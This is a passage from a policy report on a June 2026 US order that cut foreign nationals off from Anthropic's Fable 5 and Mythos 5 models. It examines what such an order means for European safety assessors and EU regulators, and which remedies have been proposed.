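Ten days later, the US government showed that it could also cut foreigners off from a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. SecureBio writes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, though older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available (Fortune, 2026).

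An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The dispute was about hacking rather than biology, and outsiders couldn't tell who was right. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter to the company gave no details.

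The government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 initially remained limited to approved American organisations.

Britain is a US ally, and its AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to The Next Web. The EU had to negotiate with the White House as well as with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

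### What such an order would do to a European assessor

If the Belgian laboratory had begun a test of an American model on Monday 1 June, planned to last 20 working days, and the same order had covered that model, the laboratory would have lost access after ten working days. If access had returned on 1 July, it would have finished on 14 July instead of 26 June. Sending its staff to work at the developer's office in San Francisco wouldn't have helped, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States.

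The wait for Mythos 5 was much longer. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but Bloomberg did not report that ENISA was testing the model until 10 September. ENISA may use it only for defensive purposes and has no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The British institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The June order no longer applied by then, so foreign assessors can lose early access even without such an order.

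Partial restrictions could be even more awkward. In early July, Europeans could use Fable 5, while only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards. An assessor limited to Fable 5 wouldn't have even AL1 access, and could test how well the safeguards work but not properly measure the abilities they restrict.

The Commission's power to compel access doesn't solve this problem. Before that power took effect in August, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But a developer under an American order could break US law by obeying the Commission and risk an EU fine by refusing. The Commission could threaten to keep the model off the EU market, but that would give it little leverage if the American government had already cut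 off European customers.

American evaluators, such as SecureBio's American staff, might be able to keep testing a restricted model for the AI Office. But they would have to exclude their foreign colleagues and might need a licence to send detailed results to Brussels.

An opinion article published by IAPP argues that the June order was a poor security measure because it excluded people by nationality instead of by the threat they posed. The order shut out a French expert defending a hospital's computers but not an American criminal. A better order would exempt assessors whom both governments had vetted. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access instead of relying on commercial contracts. An agreement between governments could name approved assessors, including biologists, and require notice before either side cut them off, though the American government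 could still withdraw from it in a crisis.

European legislators would have to decide in advance what happens when an assessor loses access to a model during an assessment. If the developer could sell the model anyway, it would have less reason to help restore access. For a new model, the safer rule is to delay sales until the assessor has finished. For a model already in use, the regulator could let sales continue for a few months, as long as the developer didn't increase the model's capabilities or weaken its safeguards.
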